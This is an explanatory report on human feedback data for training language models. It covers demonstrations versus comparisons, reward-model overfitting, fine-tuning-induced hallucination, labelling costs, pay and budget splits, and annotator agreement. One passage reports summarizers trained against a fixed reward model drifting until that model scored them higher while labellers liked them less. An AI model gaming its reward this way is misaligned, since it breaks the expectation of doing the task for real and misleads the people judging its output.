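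This explains why Ouyang and colleagues' reward model overfitted when they shuffled all their comparisons into one dataset. In a ranking of nine, each output takes part in eight comparisons. Shuffling scatters those eight through the training run, and each causes a separate update to the reward model. If the first update raises the score of output C, then when C turns up again a few thousand steps later, the model can judge the comparison partly by recognising C, without having learned anything about what makes an answer good. The model was already prone to overfitting if it saw the same data twice, and one pass over the shuffled comparisons showed it some outputs eight times.

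The team fixed this by treating all the comparisons from one prompt as a single training item. The reward model scores each of the nine outputs once. The program calculates all 36 losses from those scores, averages them and makes one update, so no output comes back later in the pass. The team trained for only one pass. The overfitting stopped, and the model became much better at predicting labellers' choices on prompts it had not seen. Training also took much less computation, since the model processed each output once instead of once per comparison.

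Averaging also gives a prompt with nine ranked outputs the same weight in training as a prompt with four, even though the longer ranking can hold four times as much information. With shuffled comparisons, it would have had six times the weight. The ideal weight is presumably somewhere in between.

Demonstrations could be repeated far more often in training. The SFT models began to overfit after one pass, getting worse at predicting the exact words of demonstrations they had not seen. Ouyang and colleagues nevertheless trained them for 16 passes, because labellers' ratings and the reward model's scores kept improving. The SFT loss measures only how well a model predicts a labeller's exact words, which is evidently a different skill from writing an answer that labellers like.

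### What did training on comparisons add?

The best-known evidence comes from InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs 73.4% of the time (± 2 points) over those of an SFT model of the same size, which had started from the same GPT-3 but learned only from demonstrations.

The ranking format may not explain the whole gain, because the InstructGPT model also had more data and computation. Labellers had ranked outputs for about 33,000 prompts on top of the 13,000 with demonstrations, and the reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts with no labels. Training the InstructGPT model took about 12 times as much computation as training the SFT model. The test prompts came from customers, who had also written most of the prompts used for ranking but few of those used for demonstrations. Some of the 73.4% may therefore reflect training on prompts more like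 those in the test. The team did not run a fair test, in which labellers would have spent the ranking hours writing more demonstrations for customers' prompts.

A second comparison in the same paper shows how much the type of demonstration matters. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Against the SFT model, which was trained on 13,000 demonstrations, the FLAN model won 29.8% of the time and the T0 model 26.8%. The public collections consisted largely of tasks that a program can grade, such as classification, but these were a minority of what customers wanted.

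Reinforcement learning from comparisons also left the model scoring lower than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The team recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage, with little effect on labellers' preferences.

The earlier summarization project provides cleaner evidence on some points. Stiennon and colleagues used about 117,000 Reddit posts, each with a summary by the person who wrote the post, as demonstrations. They then collected about 65,000 comparisons and trained models on them with RLHF. Labellers preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. For a supervised model ten times its size, trained only on the demonstrations, the figure was 43%. On a seven-point scale, labellers gave a perfect score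 to 45% of the summaries from a larger feedback-trained model (6.7 billion parameters), compared with 20% for a supervised model of that size and 23% for the Reddit users.

Part of this advantage came from length, because the feedback-trained models had learned to write longer summaries, which tend to cover more of the post. Adjusting for length statistically removed about a third of the gap between the two 6.7-billion-parameter models. Labellers would still have preferred the feedback-trained model's summaries to the Reddit users' about 65% of the time.

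The advantage carried over to news articles, which neither model had trained on. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback-trained model averaged 5.25 out of 7, compared with 4.41 for its supervised counterpart. A model of the same size trained on summaries of news scored 5.4, but its summaries were nearly twice as long. The feedback-trained model had apparently learned something fairly general from rankings of Reddit summaries.

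One of the team's smaller tests found that comparisons still helped to tell which of two fairly good summaries was better when demonstrations no longer did. A supervised model, which is trained on demonstrations, assigns a probability to any summary, so it can be used in place of a reward model by picking the more probable of two summaries. On pairs written by the feedback-trained models, this method agreed with labellers no more than half the time, no better than chance, and larger supervised models were not reliably better at it. The reward models, which are trained on comparisons, agreed with labellers 62% of the time.

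However, the demonstrations in this project were whatever Reddit users had happened to write, while trained, supervised labellers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues say a fair comparison of the two would need a similar amount of labeller time spent on high-quality demonstrations, which they considered prohibitively expensive. Later experiments with equal budgets provide more direct evidence on this question.

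### A few good demonstrations

Meta began work on the Llama 2 assistant with millions of demonstrations from public collections. Many were too uniform or too low in quality, especially for dialogue. Touvron and colleagues set the public examples aside in favour of several thousand from their own vendors, and the results improved notably. They concluded that tens of thousands of good demonstrations were enough, and stopped collecting them at 27,540.

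Meta stopped collecting demonstrations for Llama 2 partly because of a quality check. The team compared the labellers' answers with the SFT model's by hand on 180 examples, and was surprised to find that the model's were often as good. If a model already writes about as well as the labellers, paying them for more demonstrations makes little sense, so Meta moved the effort to comparisons. The check was informal, and the paper doesn't report how often the model matched the labellers. Stronger models will reach this point sooner, and developers can then have models write many of the demonstrations.

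LIMA, a 2023 project by Zhou and colleagues, went further, using only 1,000 training examples. Touvron and colleagues cite it in support of their own finding that a small, clean set can be enough for high quality. The usual explanation, which OpenAI gave for InstructGPT, is that such training mostly brings out abilities the model already has.

To give Llama 2 a sense of time, for example, Meta collected 1,000 demonstrations about dates, such as answers to "How long ago did Barack Obama become president?" Each came with the date on which the question was supposedly asked. In a few dozen manual tests afterwards, the model organised its knowledge by date quite robustly. The demonstrations could teach the model to take the date of a question into account when using the history it had already learned, but a thousand examples could not have taught it that history.

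A set of 1,000 demonstrations is not enough for every purpose. A small set works if the model already has the ability in question and the examples are consistent. Bad examples do more harm in a small set because each one makes up a larger share of the data.

Bad examples can be hard to spot in data that looks professional. Stiennon and colleagues were puzzled when their labellers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary in a widely used dataset. They looked at 20 cases in which the preference was strong. In 13, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information not in the article. The human-written summaries were probably highlights from news sites, written for readers who had already seen the headline. A model trained on summaries with added information learns to add facts that are not in the text.

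### Demonstrations of facts the model doesn't know

The same thing can happen when a demonstration is accurate. Suppose a labeller answers a question about a small town by naming the right county, and the model has never come across the fact. SFT raises the probability of that county's name, but nothing the model has learned so far supports that county over a dozen others. The example can therefore teach it to answer this kind of question with a specific name, whether or not it has any basis for one. John Schulman, the InstructGPT co-author, argued in 2023 that demonstrations can teach a model to make things up, or *hallucinate*, in this way, and several other researchers have made the same conjecture. By the same reasoning, a labeller who writes "I don't know" when the model does know trains it to withhold answers.

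A labeller can hardly avoid this problem by being careful, because it comes from a mismatch between what the labeller knows and what the model has learned. The same demonstration could harm one model but not another.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the conjecture on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They used short factual questions built from Wikidata, a public database. First they had to establish what the model knew. They put each question to it with ten different sets of worked examples, took its most probable answer each time, and drew 16 random answers as well. This let them sort the questions into four categories:

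| Category | Model's answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer always right | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer sometimes right | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | Only some random answers right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) |
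| Unknown | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. None of the test answers appeared in the training data, so the model had to rely on what it knew before fine-tuning. They took a fall in accuracy as a sign of more hallucination.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. At the point where test accuracy peaked, after five to ten passes, it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown. Up to then the unknown examples did little harm, and removing them from the data hardly changed the result. With further training, the model memorised them too, and its accuracy on other questions fell. A simple formula fits the pattern well:

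accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the whole dataset made up of known examples the model has learned, and U is the same for unknown examples. If half the dataset is known and half is unknown, the formula gives 40.6% when the model has learned all of the known half and none of the unknown half. When it has learned everything, the formula gives 36.4%, slightly less than if it had learned nothing.

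After 50 passes, a model trained only on unknown facts correctly answered just 56% of the highly known test questions, which the original model had got right every time. A model trained for 50 passes on highly known facts still answered 98% of them correctly. However, training on "maybe known" facts gave the highest accuracy on the full test (43.6%, against 40.5% for highly known facts), mainly because it helped the model with facts that it held less firmly.

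Gekhman and colleagues therefore support a qualified version of the conjecture, in which the harm comes when training continues until the model has memorised the new facts. Fifty passes is far more than developers normally use. Meta trained Llama 2 on its demonstrations for two passes, which would fall before the peak in this experiment, while InstructGPT's 16 would fall after it. The numbers don't transfer directly, because the datasets, models and training settings differ. The experiment also covers only one model and answers of a few words, whereas a demonstration for an assistant may contain a dozen facts of varying familiarity in one paragraph.

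*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews two findings by other researchers about the mechanism. In one, a fine-tuned model that can't answer a question imitates the answers its training data gave to unknown questions. In the other, a model that has learned a new fact becomes more likely to produce the name involved even in unrelated contexts. The paper's own set-up separates kinds of knowledge that earlier tests had mixed. If the first finding holds for assistants, the best demonstration for a question the model can't answer might be a reply saying that it doesn't have the answer. To write that reply, the labeller would have to know which facts the model lacks, so somebody would have to question the model first, as Gekhman and colleagues did.

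Comparisons largely avoid the problem when the model being trained wrote both outputs, because every claim in them comes from the model itself. The labeller can rank an honest "I'm not sure" above an invented answer, but only if they notice the invention, which is difficult in the cases where judging an answer is as hard as writing one.

A reward model that lacks a fact can't use it to tell a true statement from a plausible false one. Touvron and colleagues worried that if the reward model and the assistant held different information, the reward model could favour hallucinations. Meta therefore started its reward models from versions of the assistant.

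### Why comparisons go out of date

A comparison can become less useful as the model changes, even though it remains true. In the moon-landing example, C is still better than A, but knowing this is of little use once the model no longer produces anything like A. The reward model then has to compare two decent explanations for a six-year-old, and its training data includes few comparisons of that kind.

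Stiennon and colleagues measured what happens when training pushes too far on a fixed set of comparisons. They trained a series of summarizers against one reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties for drifting from the supervised model. The summaries improved at first, but with more drift, labellers liked them less and less, while the reward model predicted that they would like them more. The obvious remedy is to have labellers compare outputs from the current model. They will mark down the flaws that the old reward model scored highly, and the next reward model will learn to do the same.

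DPO has no separate reward model, but old comparisons can still be weak training data for another reason. As in the earlier example, suppose that training makes the preferred answer 148 times as probable and the rejected answer 148 times less probable. If the model would have written the preferred answer once in a billion billion attempts, it will still almost never write it. The training has an effect only if it carries over to answers that the model does write, which is more likely when the outputs in the data resemble its own. Comparisons between other models' outputs may also contain facts that this model doesn't know. Gekhman and colleagues note that their findings could apply to DPO for this reason, though they did not test it.

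There is less direct evidence for on-policy data than its reputation suggests. Lambert writes that the need for it "is not well documented". He cites Anthropic and Meta, which both found several rounds of collection and training useful, and RewardBench 2, a 2025 study of reward models by Malik and colleagues, as evidence that on-policy data works better than popular datasets of outputs from many different models.

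Older and borrowed comparisons still have some value. Meta first trained its reward models on public comparisons between other models' outputs. It kept using these after its own data arrived because it had seen no harm from them and thought they might make the reward model harder to exploit. Relying only on the latest outputs also caused a problem. In the early rounds of rejection sampling, Meta trained each version of the assistant only on the best answers from the version before, and the third version was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions fixed this.

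Demonstrations stay useful longer than rankings, because the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss for a given answer has the same target whichever model is being trained. Lambert also notes that SFT doesn't depend on a contrast between two outputs.

But demonstrations can also become outdated. A set written for one model may contain facts that its successor hasn't learned, or answer "I don't know" to questions that the successor could answer. And when the new model writes better than the labellers, as Meta began to find with Llama 2, training it to imitate their answers can limit how well it writes.

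## What does each item cost, and how should a budget be divided?

The cost of a comparison or a demonstration starts with the labeller's time multiplied by the labeller's hourly pay. The buyer also pays for checking, for the vendor's margin and for the items it throws away:

price per usable item = hourly pay × (hours to label + hours to check) ÷ (share of the price that reaches labellers × share of items the buyer keeps)

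This assumes that checkers earn the same as labellers. Researchers have measured some of the times and vendors advertise the pay, but hardly anyone publishes the other terms.

### How long an item takes

Comparing two short chat replies takes a trained labeller about a minute. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) timed 32 professional labellers from an in-house team as they judged conversations of three to five turns from Anthropic's 2022 comparison data. For each pair, a labeller chose one reply, the other or neither. Judging which reply was more helpful took 57 seconds on average, and judging which was more harmless took 56. These times are on the low side, because the researchers removed every idle pause longer than 30 seconds. Labellers may have been reading during some of those pauses, and an employer who pays by the hour pays for all of them.

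The labellers later watched a replay of their own session and explained each choice aloud. This took another 275 seconds per item for helpfulness and 309 for harmlessness, so a judgement with an explanation takes about six times as long as one without. He and colleagues collected the explanations to predict how a particular labeller would judge new pairs. They showed a language model some of that person's past judgements, and adding the explanations raised its accuracy from 50.1% to 53.7% on helpfulness and from 48.9% to 50.5% on harmlessness. The gain is small for the extra time, though the team did not test whether explanations would help to train a reward model.

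Longer answers take far more time to compare. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 to write demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers. Four labellers skimmed the source document, read two long answers and chose the better one. A comparison took about seven minutes (419 seconds), excluding outliers that the team dropped to remove breaks and distractions.

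The same labellers also marked passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons for each, such as that a passage was too wordy or misrepresented its source. This added 36 seconds per comparison, only 9%, for a total of 455 seconds. Most of the work in a hard comparison is careful reading, after which a labeller already has opinions about particular sentences. The proportional increase would probably be larger for short replies, since 36 seconds would lengthen a one-minute comparison by more than half.

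CH-Wang and colleagues turned the marks into training data by having Llama 3.1 8B, the model that wrote the answers, rewrite the disliked passages one at a time. Each version and the one before it form an extra comparison that nobody has to judge. Labellers disliked 4.7 passages per answer on average, so two answers yield about nine extra comparisons. When people compared the resulting models, the one trained on the stepwise rewrites had an Elo rating of 1634, against 1465 for the one trained on ordinary comparisons. The higher-rated model would win about 73% of the time under the usual Elo formula.

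This is a promising gain for 36 seconds of work, but the evidence is limited. The ratings come from 263 comparisons on 40 prompts, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points. The method also assumes that every rewrite improves the answer, which the researchers say is not clear for the intermediate versions.

Measured times for writing demonstrations are much harder to find, and the available figures come from workers' accounts. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), describes Katya, an out-of-work writer who joined a project run by the data vendor Mercor. Several hundred people there wrote prompts like those a user might send, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of criteria for what made the answer ideal. Each task took a few hours. That time wasn't formally measured and covers more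 than writing a demonstration, but it suggests that writing a demanding item now takes many times as long as judging one.

Here is what these times cost in labellers' pay alone, at three hourly rates. The last row takes "a few hours" to mean three.

| Task | Time | At $30 an hour | At $50 an hour | At $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two short replies | 57 seconds | $0.48 | $0.80 | $2.39 |
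| Compare two short replies and explain aloud | 333 seconds | $2.77 | $4.62 | $13.86 |
| Compare two long, difficult answers | 419 seconds | $3.49 | $5.82 | $17.46 |
| The same, with marked passages | 455 seconds | $3.79 | $6.32 | $18.96 |
| Write a prompt, an ideal answer and criteria | 3 hours | $90 | $150 | $450 |

Difficult items cost more because they take longer and often need a higher-paid annotator. A difficult comparison by an expert earning $150 an hour costs about 36 times as much as a short one by a generalist earning $30 an hour, although each produces one preferred and one rejected answer for training the reward model.

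### What labellers earn

Pay offers in late 2026 vary widely. PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, reported in *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) that recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports even higher pay at the top. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week.

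Some individual listings offer pay in the middle of the range. Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offered $50–$60 an hour for writing research questions, answers and evaluation materials. It was open to postgraduate students and to people with a degree and two or three years' experience. LinkedIn's *Legal AI Trainer, $150-$200/hour* (2026) sought senior attorneys with a US licence.

The broadest count comes from a job site, which collects advertisements and has an interest in making the work look attractive. On December 5, 2026, the front page of AITraining.jobs, *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, gave a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates, with a typical range of $35 to $150. Its *The AI Training Rate Card* breaks the rates down by platform:

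| Field | Lowest platform median | Highest platform median |
|---|---|---|
| Work in English | $12 | $160 |
| Law | $20 | $141 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 |
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 |

Two platforms can advertise rates for lawyers that differ by a factor of seven. Part of the gap comes from hiring in different countries, and part presumably from different work, since "law" may mean sorting contracts or drafting a brief. The rate for a profession is a poor guide to the price of an item unless the buyer knows which task and country it covers.

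Some vendors pay by the task, which leaves the hourly rate unknown. A Mercor listing on a legal job board, *Civil Rights Attorney*, offers $1,750–$2,150 per task, in which a lawyer builds a realistic set of work files with case memos, pleadings and email threads. At the $150–$200 an hour that senior attorneys could get elsewhere, the fee would cover about 9 to 14 hours. The job board's headline mistakenly shows the same amount as hourly pay, so an average of rates from job sites may include errors like this.

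Advertised pay is also a poor guide to what a labeller takes home. Brazeal and Shimozawa (2026), in *When you go from $2 million a month*, an article on Mercor's own site, report that the company pays over $2 million a day to more than 30,000 contractors active each week. That comes to roughly $470 per contractor per week. Sacra, an investment research firm, puts average pay for Mercor's experts above $85 an hour. If both figures are about right, the average contractor works five or six hours a week.

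The work can also stop without notice. Katya's project paused two days after she started, and a manager cancelled it a few days later. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes even elite contractors, on work paying $150 an hour or more, as expendable. This flexibility keeps a developer's costs down, but when a labeller leaves, the developer has to pay for someone else to learn the instructions.

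### What developers pay

Developers pay more than labellers earn because vendors keep a share. Sacra estimates that contractors receive 60–70% of Mercor's gross revenue, so a customer would pay $1.43 to $1.67 for every dollar a labeller earns. This is an outside estimate for one vendor, and margins elsewhere may differ. At these rates, a seven-minute comparison costs a developer $5 to $6 with a labeller who earns $30 an hour, and $25 to $29 with an expert who earns $150 an hour. The $500,000 contract in Lambert's example would buy roughly 17,000 to 100,000 such comparisons.

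Checking and discarded work add to the cost. Suppose a labeller paid $50 an hour spends 419 seconds on a comparison, a colleague on the same pay checks it for one minute, labellers receive 65% of the price, and the buyer keeps nine items out of ten. The labeller earns $5.82. The check raises the labour cost to $6.65, the vendor's margin raises the price to $10.24, and discarding a tenth of the items raises it to $11.37 per usable comparison, nearly twice what the labeller received. The one-minute check and the 10% waste are assumptions, but neither seems high given Lambert's account of how many early batches are discarded. If several people judge each pair, as three did for He and colleagues, the labour cost rises in proportion.

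The developer also employs people to write instructions, inspect batches and train test models. A vendor's price per item doesn't include this work, which may cost more than the items themselves when the order is small.

### Where the published prices come from

Very few prices per item are public, and the best-known one is an estimate. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimated the price of a human comparison to show that AI feedback costs less than a tenth as much as human feedback. They used Google Cloud's 2023 list price for having people classify text, which was $90 to $129 per 1,000 units of 50 words, or about $0.11 per unit. A Reddit post with two candidate summaries averaged 304 words, which gives $0.67 per comparison (304 ÷ 50 × $0.11).

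Lee and colleagues describe that sum as an estimate. No vendor quoted it for comparing summaries, and they did not pay it themselves, since the human comparisons they trained on came from datasets that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published. They warn that it leaves out the cost of training labellers and the difference between experts and crowd workers. The list price depends only on the number of words, so a subtle comparison costs the same as an obvious one of equal length. A price of $0.67 works out at about $40 an hour if a judgement takes one minute, which is a plausible rate, but less than $6 an hour if it takes seven.

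Later papers nevertheless treat Lee and colleagues' figure of $0.67 per comparison as a real expense. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) reports it as what they paid, and compares it with $0.50–$1.00 for a demonstration, a range taken from a 2021 paper on benchmarks. It concludes that a demonstration costs one to two times as much as a comparison, but its figures give 0.75 to 1.5 times.

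The price for demonstrations is also hard to apply to an assistant. At $30 an hour, $0.50 to $1.00 pays for one to two minutes of work. Many of InstructGPT's early demonstrations were answers short enough to write in that time, such as the sentiment of a tweet. A careful explanation of a legal question would take longer, let alone one of Katya's tasks.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that human labelling for their reward model cost $0.10 to $0.70 per pair of answers. Fewer than 20 trained labellers checked 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, taking between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each. At those rates, they checked roughly 100,000 pairs for a total of $10,000 to $70,000.

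Several things kept this cheap. Labellers could consult search engines and language models, and models had checked the answers to many factual, mathematical and programming questions before a person saw them. The team prioritised clear-cut pairs and discarded those that a labeller could not decide. Some of the researchers also labelled pairs without pay. Liu and colleagues do not report an hourly wage, but if the five-minute pairs were the ones that cost $0.70, the wage was $8.40 an hour, well below the usual advertised rates of late 2026. A developer who wants US specialists to judge difficult answers without such help can expect to pay several dollars per comparison, and often tens of dollars.

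### Demonstrations or comparisons?

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how much to spend on demonstrations and how much on comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues thought a fair test of the two would be too expensive to run with people. Raghavendra and colleagues ran one with existing and machine-generated data instead. They took models that had only been pretrained, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, trained them on varying numbers of demonstrations, and then applied DPO with varying numbers of comparisons.

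They tested four tasks separately: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems. For each task, they varied the total number of items from 100 to 20,000 and the share that were demonstrations (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%). Including tests with other model sizes and a second training method, they did more than 1,000 training runs. For the main results, they assumed that a demonstration and a comparison cost the same, so a budget of 10,000 means 10,000 items in any mix.

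With budgets below about 1,000 items, using only demonstrations worked best. With larger budgets, mixtures of demonstrations and comparisons worked best, and the ideal share of comparisons grew with the amount of data. A mixture with three comparisons for every demonstration did well across many settings. On summarization, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 items with 25% demonstrations did as well as 20,000 items with 75%.

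This pattern fits the view that demonstrations bring out what a model can already do. The first few hundred show the model what an answer should look like, and later ones repeat much of that information. Meta's choices for Llama 2 also fit this view, since its 27,540 demonstrations were only about 2% of the items it collected.

### Why the first demonstrations matter

Training on comparisons alone worked badly, which Raghavendra and colleagues call the cold-start problem. When they applied DPO directly to pretrained models, the smaller ones improved little or not at all on any task. Larger ones eventually improved at summarizing and following instructions, but made only modest progress in mathematics even with 10,000 comparisons.

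To find the cause, the researchers read 50 of the answers to mathematics problems. A pretrained model often replied with a bare word or phrase, even when the prompt asked for step-by-step working in a set format. DPO alone led the model to show some working but did not teach it the format or improve the results much. This is probably because DPO penalizes drifting from the starting model. A model that answers in one word is very unlikely to produce a worked solution, so the penalty discourages the kind of answer the task requires. Lowering β, which weakens the penalty, helped slightly in mathematics, as this explanation predicts.

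Raghavendra and colleagues kept the total at 10,000 items and tried 1,000, 100 and no demonstrations, with comparisons making up the rest. Spending 10% or less of the budget on demonstrations improved results on mathematics by 15–20% over spending it all on comparisons. Once the model had learned to write out its working, DPO could improve it without pulling it far from its starting point. The gain was more gradual for following instructions, where the pretrained model's style was closer to the goal. In mathematics, even the best split beat demonstrations alone only modestly.

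### When a demonstration costs more

Equal prices for demonstrations and comparisons are unrealistic for difficult work, so Raghavendra and colleagues reran the analysis for mathematics and instruction following, with a demonstration costing from a fifth as much as a comparison to ten times as much. Buying many demonstrations was worthwhile only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons. Otherwise, it was better to buy some demonstrations first and then spend most of the budget on comparisons.

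When demonstrations and comparisons have different prices, their shares of the items differ from their shares of the budget. If 10% of the items are demonstrations and each costs ten times as much as a comparison, demonstrations use up 53% of the budget. If a demonstration takes three hours and a comparison takes seven minutes, the cost ratio is about 26 to 1 and demonstrations use up 74%. At that ratio, a buyer who followed the advice to spend under 10% of the budget on demonstrations would get fewer than 43 of them for every 10,000 comparisons, which may be too few to fix the cold start.

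A sensible buyer would therefore begin with perhaps a few hundred demonstrations for each new kind of task, then check whether the model has learned the style of answer. After that, an extra demonstration is worth buying only if it helps more than the ten or twenty comparisons the same money would buy. It may well do so if the model never produces a good answer for labellers to choose. A demonstration may also be the better purchase when labellers have to work out the solution from scratch to judge an answer, because the two kinds of data then cost nearly the same.

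The experiments have other limits. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The team simulated labelling by drawing items from public datasets or having GPT-4o produce them, and GPT-4o also judged the summaries and the helpfulness of answers. Each model learned one task, whereas an assistant has to learn hundreds. Both training methods used a fixed set of comparisons. Fresh on-policy comparisons might have improved the models more, which would strengthen the case for spending on them. Larger models may also need fewer demonstrations to begin with. The general order, demonstrations first and then mostly comparisons, seems more reliable than the threshold of 1,000 items.

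Buyers also have to choose between more items and better-checked ones. Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to their initial set brought almost no improvement. But an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 290,000 comparisons from their curated collection, most of them labelled or filtered by models under human guidance, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

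One proposal suggests two ways to spend a budget of $50,000. The first is to collect 100,000 human-checked pairs at $0.50 each. The second is to collect 50,000 of those pairs and spend the remaining $25,000 on 500,000 pairs at $0.05 each, labelled by models that learn from the human labels. The second plan also adds several million automatically filtered pairs at $0.01 each, which would put it tens of thousands of dollars over budget.

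## How often do labellers agree, and what does disagreement mean?

Each comparison is one person's opinion, and a second labeller will often choose the other answer. In most studies, two labellers who judge the same pair agree roughly 60% to 80% of the time. Collecting more opinions on a pair helps if the first labeller made a mistake, but much less if labellers want different things from an answer, because a vote then shows only which preference is more common.

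### Percent agreement and chance

*Percent agreement* is the share of items on which two labellers make the same choice. Labellers who guess also agree sometimes: half the time when they choose between two answers, and a quarter of the time when they pick the best of four. *Chance-corrected agreement* takes this into account. For two labellers the usual measure is Cohen's kappa, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula:

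kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two labellers would agree if they chose at random but picked each option as often as they actually did. Suppose two labellers agree on 73% of pairs, and each picks the left-hand answer half the time. Expected agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%, so kappa is (0.73 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.46. A kappa of 0 means the labellers agreed no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they always agreed.

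Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one option is much more common than the others. For *PairPref* (2026), a test of how assistants use what they remember about a user, two people checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all of them and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%, so kappa was zero. They may still have been excellent judges, but one rejection is too few to tell whether they would agree about which items are bad. *SpecEval* (2025) likewise explains its low kappas by noting that most of the model responses people checked complied with the rules.

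Comparisons mostly avoid this problem if the developer shuffles which answer appears on the left, because each side then wins about half the time. But the same choices can give different kappas depending on how the developer records them. Suppose two labellers agree on 80% of pairs, and each prefers a new model's answer to an old model's 85% of the time. If the developer records choices as left or right, kappa is 0.60. If the developer records which model won, expected agreement rises to 74.5% and kappa falls to 0.22, because kappa now measures how well the labellers agree on which pairs the old model wins, rather than on which answer is better.

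Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation are also common. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of labellers and with missing labels, and it can count a small gap between ratings as less disagreement than a large one. The intraclass correlation is for numerical scores, and estimates how much of their variation comes from real differences between the items.

### What studies have found

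Three recent projects add to the figures from OpenAI's early work. For *TaP* (2025), three PhD students judged 300 pairs of Chinese-language answers. For *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of models' emotional intelligence, three people chose between replies in the same conversations. For *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence, three people gave each sample one of four labels.

| Study | Choice | Who | Percent agreement | Kappa |
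|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Most positive of 4 continuations | Labellers | 38% | 0.17 |
| | | Researchers | 62% | 0.49 |
| | Best of 4 summaries | Labellers | 46% | 0.28 |
| | | Researchers | 61% | 0.48 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Better of 2 summaries | Labellers | 72% | 0.44 |
| | | Researchers | 73% | 0.46 |
| | | Researchers, after discussion | about 95% | 0.90 |
| InstructGPT | Ranking of outputs | Training labellers | 72.6% | 0.45 |
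| | | Held-out labellers | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| *TaP* | Better of 2 answers, or a tie | PhD students | almost 80% | 0.60–0.70 |
| *AttuneBench* | Better of 2 replies | Three annotators | 57.6% | −0.02 to 0.23 |
| *SocialArena* | One of 4 labels | Three annotators | 57% | 0.42 |

AttuneBench reports its own kappas. The others are converted from percentage agreement, assuming each option was equally likely. TaP has a range because its percentage doesn't show how often the students chose a tie. The 57% for SocialArena is also a conversion. All three people agreed on 39.2% of samples, and exactly two agreed on 52.5%. When exactly two agree, one of the three pairs matches, so average pairwise agreement is 39.2% + 52.5% / 3, or about 57%.

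In their main text, Ziegler and colleagues describe the 38% and 46% as agreement between authors and labellers. But their more detailed table lists these figures for pairs of labellers, and lists 44% and 38% for an author and a labeller. The table above follows their detailed table.

After correction for chance, agreement among OpenAI's researchers hardly changed between the two summarization projects. Their raw agreement rose from 61% to 73%, but they had four options in the first project and only two in the second. The labellers' corrected agreement did rise, from 0.28 to 0.44, which fits the team's view that its earlier trouble came from poor supervision of labellers.

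Correcting for chance doesn't make the rows fully comparable, because the pairs differ in difficulty. In the second summarization project, the weakest labellers agreed with researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, which were between two varied outputs of one model. The best labellers agreed with researchers about 85% of the time on the easiest comparisons, in which a summary from the supervised model was compared with a human-written one. A team can therefore raise its agreement by choosing easier pairs, though a model learns less from them. Teams also treat ties differently. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons in which either person was indifferent, whereas TaP's students could choose a tie.

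Kappa also depends on how much agreement is expected by chance. The kappa of 0.42 for SocialArena is based on guesses spread evenly over four labels, as in the project's own baseline. If people had used only two of the labels, equally often, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa about 0.13.

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, criticises researchers for publishing agreement percentages without correcting for chance, and names InstructGPT's 72–77% as an example. Of the 55 papers Caban examined, mostly on evaluating AI agents, 26 reported no agreement statistic and five reported only percent agreement. This breakdown implies that 31 lacked a chance-corrected figure, although Caban's abstract counts only the 26. Caban picked the papers to illustrate different failures, so the shares do not describe the whole field. The criticism is fair in general, but it matters less for InstructGPT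 than for a task with one dominant label, because readers can estimate the kappa for a two-way choice themselves.

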